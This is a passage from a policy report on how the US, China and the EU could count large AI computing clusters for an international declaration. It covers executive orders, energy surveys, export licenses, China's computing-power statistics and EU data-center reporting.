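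Providers already need much of this information for billing. They know which machines a customer rented and for how long, so they can calculate the most computing the customer could have done. For example, a customer who rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days can perform at most 2.6 × 10^25 operations at 16 bits, or about 9 × 10^24 at the 34 percent utilization that Heim and colleagues use in one example. Both figures are well below the 10^26 operations at which a training run became reportable under the 2023 order. The provider can therefore rule out a reportable run on its own machines without looking at the customer's code or data.

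Keeping records is a lighter duty than reporting them. In many cases the provider would hold the details and hand them over only when the law required it, while regulators received aggregated figures. That would ease some of the worries about a central database. But it would not be enough for a national declaration, because the national authority would have to know at least the location and size of each cluster.

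Heim and colleagues expected the 2023 order's duty to report computing clusters to show the government the most significant computing infrastructure in the country. They thought the threshold was too high to cover every cluster capable of training a leading model, but still useful for finding out which companies mattered. They also noted that nobody had a clear way to check the reports.

Checking matters most where the provider and the developer have the same interests. Google trains models in its own data centers, Microsoft had close financial ties to OpenAI, and Amazon had them to Anthropic. Heim and colleagues think the incentive to collude on false reports is unusually strong in such cases. A customer might also split a training run among several providers, each of which would see only a harmless part. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks, protection for whistleblowers, possibly licenses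 for providers, and a registry of chip sales and transfers. The sales registry is the most useful of these for a declaration, because it would come from companies with less reason to hide a particular cluster. Cloud records are good evidence of what customers did with known hardware, but they don't reliably show that a provider has disclosed all of its hardware.

### The revocation and what followed

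Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, along with dozens of other Biden orders, through Executive Order 14148 on his first day back in office. The Commerce Secretary therefore no longer had instructions to collect reports on clusters. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, Trump told officials to review all agency actions taken under the AI order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with his AI policy.

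The proposed rule, open for comment until October 11, 2024, was still unfinished. It lost its purpose but kept part of its legal basis, because the bureau had also cited the Defense Production Act and the older delegation of powers. The new administration could have completed some version of it on those grounds but chose not to. It is unclear whether the bureau ever formally withdrew the proposal.

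It is also unclear what the bureau did with the answers to the 2024 survey. The Act's confidentiality rules did not depend on Biden's order, so its revocation gave nobody a right to publish the answers. They would be of little use for a declaration now, because they date from two chip generations ago and came only from companies that developed models.

Most of the Defense Production Act's powers, including the power to demand information, expire unless Congress renews them. Four provisions are exempt. The other powers lapsed after September 30, 2025, and Congress revived them in November with a new deadline of January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). In December, Congress moved the deadline to September 30, 2026, according to the report's 2026 update.

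The powers appear to have survived that date too. In October 2026 Trump invoked the Act to raise oil production, as Jeyaretnam (2026) reported in *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*. In November the Pentagon and the same Commerce bureau announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities on the obstacles to industrial 3D printing, according to Newsroom America. A president could therefore probably order a survey of AI clusters.

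A bill in the House would extend the Act to September 30, 2031, raise the maximum fine for withholding information to $100,000, and set up a subcommittee to study technologies including AI and semiconductors. The Congressional Research Service mentions no duty to report computing clusters in its overview of the bill. The House Committee on Financial Services approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, but the Senate had no matching bill by mid-August.

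### Why an executive order is a weak base for a treaty commitment

A president can cancel an executive order without a vote in Congress or notice to other countries. If the United States had promised in 2024 to declare its large clusters every 90 days, the government would still have owed those declarations after January 20, 2025, but companies would no longer have had a standing duty to report the data needed for them. Other governments can foresee this problem. Before agreeing to report on its own companies, China, for example, would have good reason to ask what would happen to American reporting after the next election.

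Executive action does have the advantage of speed. The bureau sent out its survey 88 days after Biden signed the order. If companies then had 30 days to answer, a government would have two days left to check and combine the answers before the 120-day deadline that Scher and colleagues set for the first register. The permanent rule took far longer. The bureau proposed it after 317 days and had not completed it when the order ended after 448. An executive order could serve until Congress passed a law, but the bureau's experience suggests that preparations should start well before a treaty takes effect.

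Moving the duty from the order to the Defense Production Act would not make it much safer. Congress has renewed parts of the Act at least 53 times since 1950, and in the last 40 years the powers have lapsed at least twice, once for about ten months in 1990 and 1991. Under the proposed rule, third-quarter notices would have been due on October 15, 2025, when the power to demand them had lapsed. A company could have declined to answer, and the US declaration for that quarter might have been incomplete even though nobody in the government had intended to break the agreement.

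A company might also argue that filling in a declaration for an international body falls outside the Act's purpose, since Congress granted the information power to support the national defense. The government could reply that limiting a rival's AI also serves national defense. It might win, but a treaty partner would not want the data it receives to depend on the outcome. Heim and colleagues doubt that the Act is sufficient, because it lets the government collect information for industrial assessments but does not establish continuing channels for sharing and verifying it. The order's separate provision on foreign cloud customers drew on emergency economic powers, which last only while a president maintains a declared national emergency.

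Heim and colleagues conclude that the government will probably need new legislation. To support a treaty, the law would have to give one office a permanent duty to keep the registry, cover existing clusters as well as new ones, set penalties large enough to matter to a company with billions of dollars in hardware, and authorize the office to use the records for the national declaration. A later Congress could repeal the law, but only openly and with the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses, so the other parties to the treaty would have more warning than they would have had in January 2025.

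## What US agencies can still count

Since January 2025, companies have had no standing federal duty to report their computing clusters. If the US government had to prepare a declaration now, it would start from records that agencies keep for other reasons. The most relevant are energy statistics, which cover buildings in the United States, and export licenses, which cover chips bound for other countries.

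### The pilot surveys

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy, launched three voluntary pilot studies of data centers on March 25, 2026. It had identified 196 companies with data centers in the chosen areas, and planned online questionnaires for Texas and Washington state and in-person interviews for Northern Virginia and Washington, DC (EIA 2026). Each company could satisfy the request by describing one data center, however many it ran in the area, so even complete answers from all 196 would not have provided a count of sites.

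That same day, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley asked EIA for a mandatory annual survey. In their letter, released by Senator Warren's office (2026), they mentioned a pledge by seven technology companies to pay for the power plants and grid upgrades they need. The senators wanted data to hold the companies to that pledge. Checking who pays for electricity requires meter readings but little information about chip models, which helps explain EIA's choice of questions.

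EIA (2026) replied on April 9 that the pilots had to be voluntary because of the type of federal clearance it was using. It was asking companies about annual electricity consumption, on-site generation, the type of data center, its age and floor area, cooling, and "server metrics", though each company would see only some of the questions. EIA planned a second round in at least three more states, to finish by September 30, and then a mandatory national survey.

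The pilots also covered power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the electricity a whole site uses divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. Suppose a data center reports using 438,000 megawatt-hours in a year (an average of 50 MW) and a PUE of 1.25. Its computing equipment then drew 40 MW on average, enough to run about 31,000 H100s in servers at full power. The same site could instead hold about 16,000 Rubin chips, with about twice the total speed at 16-bit precision, or only ordinary web servers.

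The pilots might narrow that range, depending on what EIA means by "server metrics," which it did not define in its announcement or its letter. A question about the number of servers would help a little. The other topics do not cover the model or number of AI chips, the network between them, or the customers who use them.

### Form EIA-872

EIA proposed the national survey on November 27, 2026. Form EIA-872 would go every year to data centers with an IT design capacity of at least 1 MW, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). EIA expects 1,400 respondents to spend a total of 12,200 hours a year on it. That is about 8.7 hours each, far less than the 333 hours per company in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal.

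EIA would collect data on energy consumption and "energy-related physical and operational characteristics". Its Federal Register notice did not list the questions or state whether companies would have to answer them. Voltgrid News found no published results from the pilots. A mandatory form still seems likely, given EIA's letter to Warren. The agency also has the legal authority to require answers, and it cites the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974 as the basis for its existing mandatory surveys. But the public can comment until January 26, 2027, and the White House budget office has to approve the form after that.

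The survey would be the federal government's best list of places to look. Its 1 MW threshold corresponds to about 784 H100s and applies to the whole data center, so a small AI cluster inside a large building would still be at a listed site. A campus whose buildings share power and cooling also counts as a data center, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of an American legal article. That makes it harder for an owner to stay below the threshold by dividing a site into separate buildings.

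However, the threshold will cover less computing power as chips improve. At 16-bit precision, 250 Rubin chips are about as fast as 1,000 H100s but need only about 0.6 MW. A company could put them in a separate small building and never receive the form.

The answers would also come far too late for a treaty that requires updates every 90 days. EIA plans to run the survey in 2027 and ask about the previous year, so a cluster that started operating in January 2027 would first appear in the 2028 survey. EIA would publish only aggregated figures, because federal law restricts what it may do with individual answers to a statistical survey.

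### Could EIA ask about chips?

Adding the model and number of AI chips to Form EIA-872 would take two questions, which outsiders can propose during the comment period. The reporting requirements for cryptocurrency miners, which included a count of installed equipment, are a loose precedent. The Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, predicted that federal energy reporting for data centers would resemble those requirements, but it expected the rule too early, in 2024.

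EIA tried to start the cryptocurrency survey in early 2024 under an emergency procedure, without the usual comment period, and dropped it within weeks, after a Texas industry group and a mining company sued. This time EIA is following the ordinary procedure, which is slower but gives opponents fewer grounds to sue.

EIA could justify asking about chip models, even if companies object that these are none of an energy agency's business, because federal researchers already use equipment numbers to estimate electricity demand. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) multiplies shipments of servers and other devices by the estimated annual consumption of each device, then adds cooling. It projects that data centers will use 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 11.8 percent of US electricity, with scenarios from 9.5 to 15.3 percent. Better counts of installed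 chips would improve such estimates.

The model by Smith and colleagues could also give a national authority a rough check on its totals, since equipment that companies have bought should be installed somewhere. The authority could not use it to identify which owners had failed to report. The 2030 figure depends on planned purchases, which can change.

People interested in energy are already pressing for a more detailed survey. In *Information is Power* (2026), the advocacy group ARI asks Congress to order mandatory EIA reporting that separates the electricity used by IT equipment, cooling and power delivery. It also wants AI training reported separately from inference, the running of finished models. ARI complains that researchers have so little primary data that estimates for a single chatbot query range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours. Electricity figures for IT equipment would still not give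 a treaty body a count of chips. The split between training and inference would interest it greatly, but a landlord who rents out halls may not know what the tenants are computing.

### Utilities and grid operators

A data center's electricity supplier keeps its own record of the site's consumption and has less reason than the operator to hide it. Congress has just made such records more useful through the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a law mainly about permits for energy projects. It passed the Senate 62 to 33 in November 2026. Trump signed it on December 3, according to CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026). Utilities will have to report electricity sold to data centers separately, according to Edwards's *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (2026), which relies on a sponsor's fact sheet. They will report it on Form EIA-861, an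 existing annual form that 商傳媒 says EIA must now revise.

Suppose a utility reports that it sold 5 terawatt-hours to data centers in a year, while the operators in its area report buying 4.2 on Form EIA-872. The missing 0.8 terawatt-hours would be an average load of 91 MW over the year. Sites below 1 MW may account for part of it, but EIA would have good reason to look for a large site that had not answered. The comparison fails where a data center generates its own power, because the utility did not sell it that power. This makes the pilots' questions about on-site generation more important.

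Grid operators, concerned about stability, are also starting to list their largest customers. 商傳媒 reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has approved a plan requiring utilities in the area covered by PJM, the eastern grid operator, to report users of 50 MW or more to a large-load registry. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that PJM and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes grid reliability standards, each sent FERC further proposals on computing loads in November. NERC's standards would apply to data centers of at least 50 MW with high-voltage connections.

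A 50 MW threshold would cover most of the clusters that the 2023 order was meant to cover. A cluster that reached the order's threshold of 10^20 OP/s at 16 bits would draw about 129 MW if it used H100s and about 63 MW if it used Rubin chips. Either would be listed as long as it took its power from the grid. A cluster of Rubin chips that reached 10^20 OP/s only at 4 bits would not be listed, because it could draw as little as 7 MW.

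### Bills in Congress

Two House bills would require data centers themselves to report. The Clean Cloud Act, which Representative Stephen Cohen introduced in November 2025, has by far the lower threshold. It would cover data centers and cryptocurrency mines with more than 100 kilowatts of installed IT power, enough for about 78 H100s. According to congress.wiki, they would report their location, electricity use, on-site generation and power contracts to the Environmental Protection Agency and EIA each year. Their utilities would report too, so officials could compare the two reports for each site. Congress.wiki lists no progress on the bill since the day it was introduced.

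Representatives Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer have proposed annual reports from AI data centers above 50 MW. Their bill is aimed more directly at AI, but a site with 39,000 H100s would fall just below the threshold. Officials would also have to decide which sites count as AI data centers, which is hard without asking what chips they contain. Neither bill is law, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

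### Export licenses

The Commerce Department can count the chips it licenses for export. Each license application must state the product, quantity and value, and give the names and addresses of the foreign buyer and end user. An official could add up the licenses to learn how many chips of each model the department had allowed a particular company in a particular country to receive.

Adding up the quantities on export licenses would give an upper limit, because exporters may ship less than a license permits. For licensed shipments from the United States, the exporter also files an electronic declaration with the actual quantity. But a chip made in Taiwan can go straight to a buyer in a third country, leaving no US shipment to declare even if the sale needed a US license. The listed address may also be that of an office rather than the data center where the chips end up.

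After delivery, the exporter has to report on the chips only if the license or a specific rule requires it. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would have made exporters notify the department when they learned that a chip was somewhere other than its authorized location. This requirement would have improved the records of exported chips without adding any records of domestic ones.

The records are hard to compare from one year to the next because the rules on which exports need a license change often. In March 2026 the department withdrew a draft rule, and in November it issued an interim final rule on third-party data centers abroad. That rule may add to what the government knows about foreign sites, but a US cloud provider that buys chips for a building in Virginia needs no export license.

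Officials also can't work out the domestic total by subtracting licensed exports from sales. Suppose a chip maker sells a million chips in a year and the department has licensed the export of 150,000. The other 850,000 may be in the United States, or in countries where the buyers did not need a license. Only the maker's sales records would show how many went to each.

License records would therefore help the United States more with checking other countries' declarations than with writing its own. If the department had licensed the export of 30,000 chips to a company in a country that declared only 10,000, American officials could ask about the other 20,000. The records could also support a separate list of hardware that US companies hold abroad.

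If the US government needed to count domestic chips quickly, it would do better to order a new survey under the Defense Production Act. The Commerce Department could ask companies directly for chip models, quantities and addresses, and could use grid operators' lists of large electricity users to help decide which companies to ask. The table compares this survey with the existing and proposed sources.

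| Source | Unit | Coverage | Legal force | Usefulness for a US declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIA pilots | Electricity use, site features, "server metrics" | At least one site per company, 196 companies in the first three areas | Voluntary | Low; a test of the questions |
| Form EIA-872 | Electricity use, site features | Data centers of 1 MW or more, about 1,400 respondents | Proposed; not yet clear whether mandatory | Good as a list of sites, but no confirmed chip data, and figures from the previous year |
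| Revised Form EIA-861 | Electricity sold to data centers | Utilities' customers; misses on-site generation | Required by a law signed in December 2026 | A check on whether sites are missing |
| Large-load registry | Megawatts | Users of 50 MW or more, in PJM's area at least | Approved by FERC | Good for finding the largest sites |
| Model by Smith and colleagues | Equipment shipments, electricity use | Whole country | None; a research estimate | A rough check on national totals |
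| Clean Cloud Act | Electricity use, location | Sites above 100 kW of IT power | Bill, no progress since introduction | Would give a long list of sites, without chips |
| Barragán-Beyer bill | Annual site reports | AI data centers above 50 MW | Bill | Would cover only the largest AI sites |
| Export licenses | Chips, by model and quantity | Exports that need a license | Mandatory | None for chips at home; good for checking other states |
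| Defense Production Act survey | Whatever officials ask, including chips | Companies that receive it | Mandatory if ordered; maximum fine $10,000 | High, but a single snapshot unless repeated |

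## China's computing-power statistics and planning

Chinese officials publish a national total for AI computing several times a year, which no US agency does. They treat computing power (算力, *suanli*) as infrastructure that the state should plan, like the electricity grid. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates telecommunications and sets the main targets. The National Data Administration (NDA), founded in 2023, compiles its own statistics. CAICT, a research academy under MIIT, supplies much of the analysis.

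MIIT's latest total is 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, up 146 percent in a year, as 周 and 赵 reported in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (2026). One EFLOPS is 10^18 FLOP/s, so the total is about 26 times the reporting threshold in the 2023 US order. MIIT's figure covers only "intelligent computing", meaning AI chips. CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告（2026年）* (2026) treats general-purpose computing and supercomputing as separate categories.

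### What the totals measure

MIIT gave its June 2026 total of 2,185 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision (周 and 唐, 2026, *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS*). NDA used the same precision for its end-July total of 2.45 million PFLOPS, or 2,450 EFLOPS (高 and 向, 2026, *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS*). The September announcement does not state a precision, but its figure is consistent enough with the earlier ones that 16 bits is a safe assumption. None of the three announcements specifies whether the speeds assume sparsity.

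The two agencies' totals don't quite match. MIIT counted 1,882 EFLOPS at the end of March, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). Its total then grew by 303 EFLOPS in the second quarter and 407 in the third. If growth was steady within the third quarter, the total would have reached about 2,320 EFLOPS by the end of July. NDA's figure is 130 EFLOPS higher, a difference of about the combined speed of 130,000 H100s. Uneven growth may explain the difference, but the agencies may also be counting different sites.

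Figures from before 2025 are much harder to compare. Huanqiu's *互联互通推动算力随需获取* gives a national total of 280 EFLOPS for the end of 2024, of which 90 EFLOPS, or 32 percent, was intelligent computing. The Digital China Summit (2025) put intelligent computing alone at 748 EFLOPS in the first quarter of 2025, supposedly 35 percent of the total. That implies a total of about 2,140 EFLOPS, nearly eight times that of the end of 2024, although the number of racks had grown by only 18.5 percent. The most likely explanation is that officials had switched to quoting the speed of AI chips at 16 bits, instead of at a higher precision at which the same chips are much slower.

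The 35 percent share seems to come from the old method. Computing power other than intelligent computing totaled 190 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, so if AI chips provided another 748 EFLOPS, their share would be about 80 percent. Local shares are higher. Guizhou province put its share for 2025 at over 90 percent, according to China Daily (2026), and 廉 (2026) gives 96 percent for Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia.

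Calculating any such share requires adding speeds at different precisions. The Shenzhen Municipal Government's computing plan, *深圳市算力基础设施高质量发展行动计划（2024-2025）*, set 2025 targets of 14 EFLOPS of general-purpose computing at 32 bits, 25 EFLOPS of intelligent (AI) computing at 16 bits and 2 EFLOPS of supercomputing at 64 bits. If officials add these figures directly, AI accounts for 61 percent of the total. If they first multiply each speed by its number of bits, as in the score that Scher and colleagues use, AI accounts for 41 percent. MIIT could settle which method to use, because its draft guide of October 2025 calls for more than 50 computing-power standards by 2027, according to LexisNexis' *MIIT Seeks Comments on Guide for the Development of a System* (2025).

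Different methods had already produced conflicting totals in older CAICT publications, translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. One put the computing power of China's data center infrastructure at 140 EFLOPS for 2021, but also gave a total of 202 EFLOPS, 44 percent higher, alongside six years of server shipments. An earlier paper put the intelligent share at over 40 percent in 2020. Anyone who compared that with the 32 percent for 2024 would wrongly conclude that AI's share had fallen.

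Officials also count "standard racks" of 2.5 kW each. In June 2026, 15.56 million were in use, according to *全国一体化算力统筹迈出新步伐* (邵, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Economic Daily. That is a capacity of 38.9 gigawatts (GW), but it includes equipment of every kind, from web servers to AI chips. NDA also published a count of 42 clusters with at least 10,000 AI chips each at the end of 2025, according to *报告指出：我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (高, 2026). This count is closer to what a treaty body would want, though it does not identify the clusters' owners or locations. The table also uses a mid-2025 figure from *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS* (Huanqiu, 2025).

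| End of | Intelligent computing, EFLOPS | Standard racks, millions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 90 (older method) | | Huanqiu |
| March 2025 | 748 | 10.43 | Digital China Summit |
| June 2025 | 788 | 10.85 | Huanqiu |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 13.73 | 高 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | | Xinhua Daily Telegraph |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 15.56 | 周 and 唐; racks from 邵 |
| July 2026 | 2,450 | | 高 and 向 |
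| September 2026 | 2,592 | | 周 and 赵 |

The totals appear to measure installed capacity, whether or not it is in use. MIIT reported that 71.4 percent of rack space held equipment in June 2026, but some of that equipment may be idle. Readers could also easily mistake planned or contracted capacity for working capacity. For example, China Mobile has contracted for more than 7 GW of AI data centers, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026).

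The unit may change again. Speakers at a Shanghai industry summit in January 2026 described a move toward measuring performance in tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, instead of FLOPS (Shanghai Municipal Government's *Computing power paradigm shift spurs Shanghai's AI infrastructure push* (2026)). Tokens are useful for pricing AI services, but a total in tokens would be nearly useless for counting hardware because the number a chip can process depends heavily on the model it runs.

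### How officials collect the figures

MIIT runs an annual stocktake of computing resources through its provincial counterparts. The round for 2023 covered data centers of more than 100 standard racks, with separate forms for sites in use, under construction or planned, and for small "edge" sites near users (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2024)). Companies returned the forms by email and on stamped paper. For the 2024 round, operators entered each site in an online registration system, part of MIIT's China Computing Power Platform. The Shanghai commission's notice, *上海市经济信息化委关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025), gave them a week to do so.

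A threshold of 100 standard racks equals 250 kW, enough for about 196 H100s in servers at full power. That is half the European Union's threshold and a quarter of the one proposed for EIA's American survey. It would still miss many of the clusters covered in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, which applies to clusters of 16 or more H100s.

The closest thing to a chip registry was a joint 2025 stocktake of computing power by MIIT, NDA and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main planning agency. It recorded figures as of midnight on March 31. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization required the city's telecom operators, cloud providers and other infrastructure companies to report on built, unfinished and planned sites (*上海市经济和信息化委员会关于开展本市算力摸底工作的通知*, 2025). The topics included computing power, investment, rack occupancy, the number of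 chips and the share made in China.

Officials can use chip counts to check a report without visiting the site. Suppose a site claims 10,000 chips, all Chinese, with a combined 16-bit speed of 9.9 EFLOPS. Each chip would have to be as fast as an H100. If the site's declared supplier sells only slower chips, the company has either exaggerated the site's speed or misdescribed its hardware. The notice's list of topics does not include chip models or serial numbers, so officials would probably have to ask for those separately.

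The procedure was weaker, giving companies only five days from the date of the notice to deliver two stamped paper copies and a USB drive. Companies were primarily responsible for the accuracy of their figures and in principle could not change them after submission. The ban on changes makes it harder to adjust a figure later for political reasons, but it also discourages companies from correcting honest mistakes. The 2024 US proposal at least allowed companies 14 days to complete a deficient answer.

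NDA also runs an annual survey of data resources that includes some questions on computing. The survey's rulebook, the National Data Administration's *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025), describes combining a full count with a survey of key organizations. Most companies and laboratories file online, and the provincial data office checks their answers before NDA does. Headquarters of central state-owned enterprises add up their subsidiaries' figures and report directly to NDA. Companies must declare whether they are subsidiaries of such an enterprise, which should help NDA avoid counting the same machines twice.

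The forms are much weaker on computing than on data. Organizations report their capacity in trillions of FLOP/s, in a single figure that combines ordinary processors and AI chips, without stating the numerical precision. They also report the percentage of AI servers, which state-owned enterprises calculate from the number of servers, but banks and data companies calculate from the servers' storage space. If a tenth of a company's servers were AI servers with little storage, the storage method could give 2 percent instead of 10. NDA can't determine from either percentage how much of the reported capacity comes from AI chips.

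NDA's checks on the answers don't help much either. On the form for state-owned enterprises, the only arithmetic check on the computing figure is that it must be at least as large as the percentage of AI servers. This compares a speed with a percentage, so a company could overstate its capacity a hundredfold and still pass. Officials are also supposed to query large changes from the previous year, but a company that has actually tripled its capacity would trigger the same query as one that added a zero by mistake.

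Some owners do not have to answer the survey's computing questions. A carmaker with revenue above 100 million yuan and its own AI data center has to fill in a form, but that form has no field for computing power. A company that rents out AI chips would belong to the information technology sector, where the survey covers companies that spend at least 10 percent of revenue on developing data technology. If it spent 5 percent, it would have no form to file unless it qualified in some other way. MIIT's stocktake should cover both companies if their sites are large enough, so using both sources is better than using either one alone.

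NDA's survey is due by February 28 for the previous calendar year, and MIIT's stocktake is also annual, so a new cluster might not appear for more than a year, as with EIA's planned survey. Neither can by itself produce a new total for July or September, so the agencies must either collect more frequent reports or estimate the growth since the last count.

### Hubs, targets and platforms

Chinese planners use these figures to decide where to put new capacity. Under the "East Data, West Computing" program, they direct data centers toward eight national hubs, several in western regions with cheaper power, and build fast network links to the eastern cities where most customers are. The eight hubs and three newer zones for coordinating computing with electricity supply hold over 85 percent of the country's intelligent computing, according to 高 and 向. Inspectors would therefore know where to start,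 but the computing elsewhere could be as much as 367 EFLOPS, more than the national total reported for 2024 under the older method.

Targets have had the same trouble with units as the statistics. MIIT's *算力基础设施高质量发展行动计划* (2023), an action plan for computing infrastructure, set a target of more than 300 EFLOPS by 2025, with intelligent computing making up 35 percent. China was close at the end of 2024, with 280 EFLOPS and 32 percent. A year later it had 1,590 EFLOPS of intelligent computing alone, but the numerical precision used in the count had probably changed, so the figure doesn't show that China beat the target fivefold. The new five-year plan for the sector sets a goal of 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing by 2030, nearly four times the total for September 2026.

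MIIT's 2025 plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, aims to connect computing sites that belong to different owners. It calls for giving computing resources standard identifiers, which national, regional and industry platforms will collect. The platforms should connect the leading companies' public computing resources by the end of 2026, and nearly all public computing in the country by 2028. MIIT has approved 17 regional nodes so far.

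This system of identifiers would resemble a registry in some respects, since each resource would have an official label in a shared system. The identifiers are meant to help customers find computing power and move work between providers. An identifier could remain valid after the provider replaced the chips behind it, so it is no substitute for a serial number. The plan also covers only "public" computing, which seems to mean capacity that outsiders can use. It apparently would not require a company to label 50,000 chips that it kept for training its own models.

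The monitoring platforms come closest to a live inventory. In August 2025, MIIT's China Computing Power Platform was connected to ten provincial platforms. In September 2026, MIIT announced that it had achieved coordinated monitoring nationwide, though 邵 describes the connection of all 31 provincial platforms as work in progress. Connecting a provincial platform also does not bring in every cluster in the province.

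NDA has published a more useful number, the share of computing power covered by its national monitoring and scheduling platform. At the end of July 2026, the platform covered 1.45 million of the country's 2.45 million PFLOPS, or 59 percent. The other 1 million PFLOPS must have been counted another way, perhaps through a stocktake, a company report or an estimate. Two weeks later, MIIT made its claim of nationwide monitoring, presumably about its own platform. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless "nationwide" means every province rather than every machine.

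Some of the coverage depends on companies volunteering. In 2026 the Shanghai Data Bureau and the Shanghai Communications Administration invited companies to apply as computing suppliers to the city's platform (*上海市数据局、上海市通信管理局关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知*, 2026). Successful applicants promise to report the type and amount of their computing power and to serve local customers through the platform. These terms are attractive to a provider with chips to rent out, but much less so to a developer that needs all of its own chips.

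### Does central planning produce an accurate inventory?

There are good reasons to think that Beijing knows more about its country's computing power than Washington does, although having five-year plans for computing doesn't guarantee that it knows exactly what it has. Chinese officials have run repeated national stocktakes with a low threshold for inclusion, and in 2025 they asked for chip counts. The three big telecom operators (China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom) are state-owned and report to the National Data Administration (NDA) through their headquarters. Local governments control land and can withhold support, so a company could hardly build a large commercial site without several government offices finding out.

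Officials also inspect computing sites for energy efficiency. Shanghai's 2026 energy inspections include computing sites above 800 standard racks, or 2 MW, according to the municipal commission's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026). Under MIIT's inspection manual, *数据中心能效专项监察工作手册* (2024), companies first check themselves and officials then review the results. An inspector could count chips during the same visit, but would need new instructions.

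Yet Chinese sources themselves describe the inventory as incomplete. 邵 lists an unclear baseline of resources and slow monitoring among the sector's recent problems, and presents the national platform as the remedy. The three agencies' joint stocktake in 2025 also suggests that MIIT's annual rounds had not given them a reliable count.

Local officials have reasons to report high figures. Guizhou announced over 150 EFLOPS for 2025, nearly three times its 2024 figure, and set a target of 190 for 2026. Hohhot advertises its 125,000 PFLOPS and its first place in a national index of green computing, and spends 128 million yuan a year supporting the industry, including 50 million in computing vouchers. An official whose superiors have set a growth target would be tempted to count a cluster due to open next month, or to rate chips at the numerical precision that gives the highest speed. These incentives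 don't prove that anyone falsified a figure.

Regional totals can also add up to too much even when every region reports honestly. Under Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026), Chongqing aims to have 100,000 PFLOPS available for scheduling by 2027, partly from sites in Xinjiang, more than 2,000 kilometers away. If Chongqing counts the computing power it can use and Xinjiang counts the computing power located there, the same chips appear in both totals. NDA's survey should avoid this double counting because it assigns most respondents to the place where they are located. Comparing the sum of all provincial totals with the national total would be an easy way to find out how common the problem is.

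Chips in idle centers still belong in an inventory. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025年）* (2025) found that use varies widely among AI data centers, especially those built mainly by local governments or state investment companies. This variation suggests that some officials cared more about building capacity than about finding customers for it. It also means that a treaty body could not reliably estimate a region's hardware from how much computing its customers buy.

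Electricity records provide a rough independent check on the rack count. Computing sites used 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, according to China Electronics News (2026), an average of 19.4 GW. At the average PUE of 1.42 that MIIT reported in mid-2025, about 13.7 GW of this went to computing equipment, or about half the 27.1 GW capacity of the racks in use at that time. That share is plausible when many racks are empty and servers seldom run at full power, so the rack count is unlikely to be wildly wrong.

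The same check is almost useless for AI chips. If the 788 EFLOPS of mid-2025 came from hardware as efficient as H100 servers, that hardware would draw at most 1 GW. If officials had overstated the capacity by 20 percent, the missing machines would account for less than 0.2 GW, a little over 1 percent of the power that computing equipment used and too little to detect in a national electricity total. Meter readings for individual sites would be far more informative.

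Private owners with something to hide are a harder problem than officials who exaggerate. A company with smuggled Nvidia chips has reason to leave them out of any record that might leak and expose its supplier, or to report them as another model. The National Bureau of Statistics' *数字经济统计监测制度* (2026) sets out modest penalties under the Statistics Law, which governs NDA's survey. A company that files false or incomplete data faces a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, or in serious cases up to 500,000 yuan (about $74,000), which is less than the price of three H100s in 2025. Chinese officials have many other ways to punish a company, so the fine probably understates the risk of lying, but they must first detect the false report.

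NDA's survey covers only mainland China, so a declaration that included Hong Kong would need another source. Its respondents include state-owned companies and national laboratories, and the laboratories report both the computing power they own and what they rent. The rulebook requires defense manufacturers with secret names to file under their public ones. The armed forces are not on the list of respondents. Their computing power could still be in the published national totals if another office supplied a figure, but a foreign government could not tell from the statistics whether it was included.

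## What the European Union collects

The European Union already requires most large data centers to report every year, a requirement the United States is only now planning. Under the recast Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, member states must require owners and operators to report on data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power, enough for about 390 H100s. The European Commission, the EU's executive, keeps the reports in one database. The database is meant to help save energy and water, but it is also the closest thing to a trial run of a compute registry. In the first round, only about a third of the data centers estimated to be in the EU reported.

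### What operators report

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets the reporting rules. The first reports were due on September 15, 2024, and later reports are due each May 15 for the previous calendar year. Operators file through a national scheme if their country has one, and otherwise directly to the European database. A company with data centers in five towns files five reports, and two operators on one campus file separately.

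Each report gives the site's name, owner, operator, municipality, type and opening date, followed by 24 indicators. Most of these concern energy, cooling, water and waste heat. A registrar of compute would be more interested in the installed IT power, the electricity the IT equipment used, and the capacity of the servers. Operators do not report the number or model of their AI chips.

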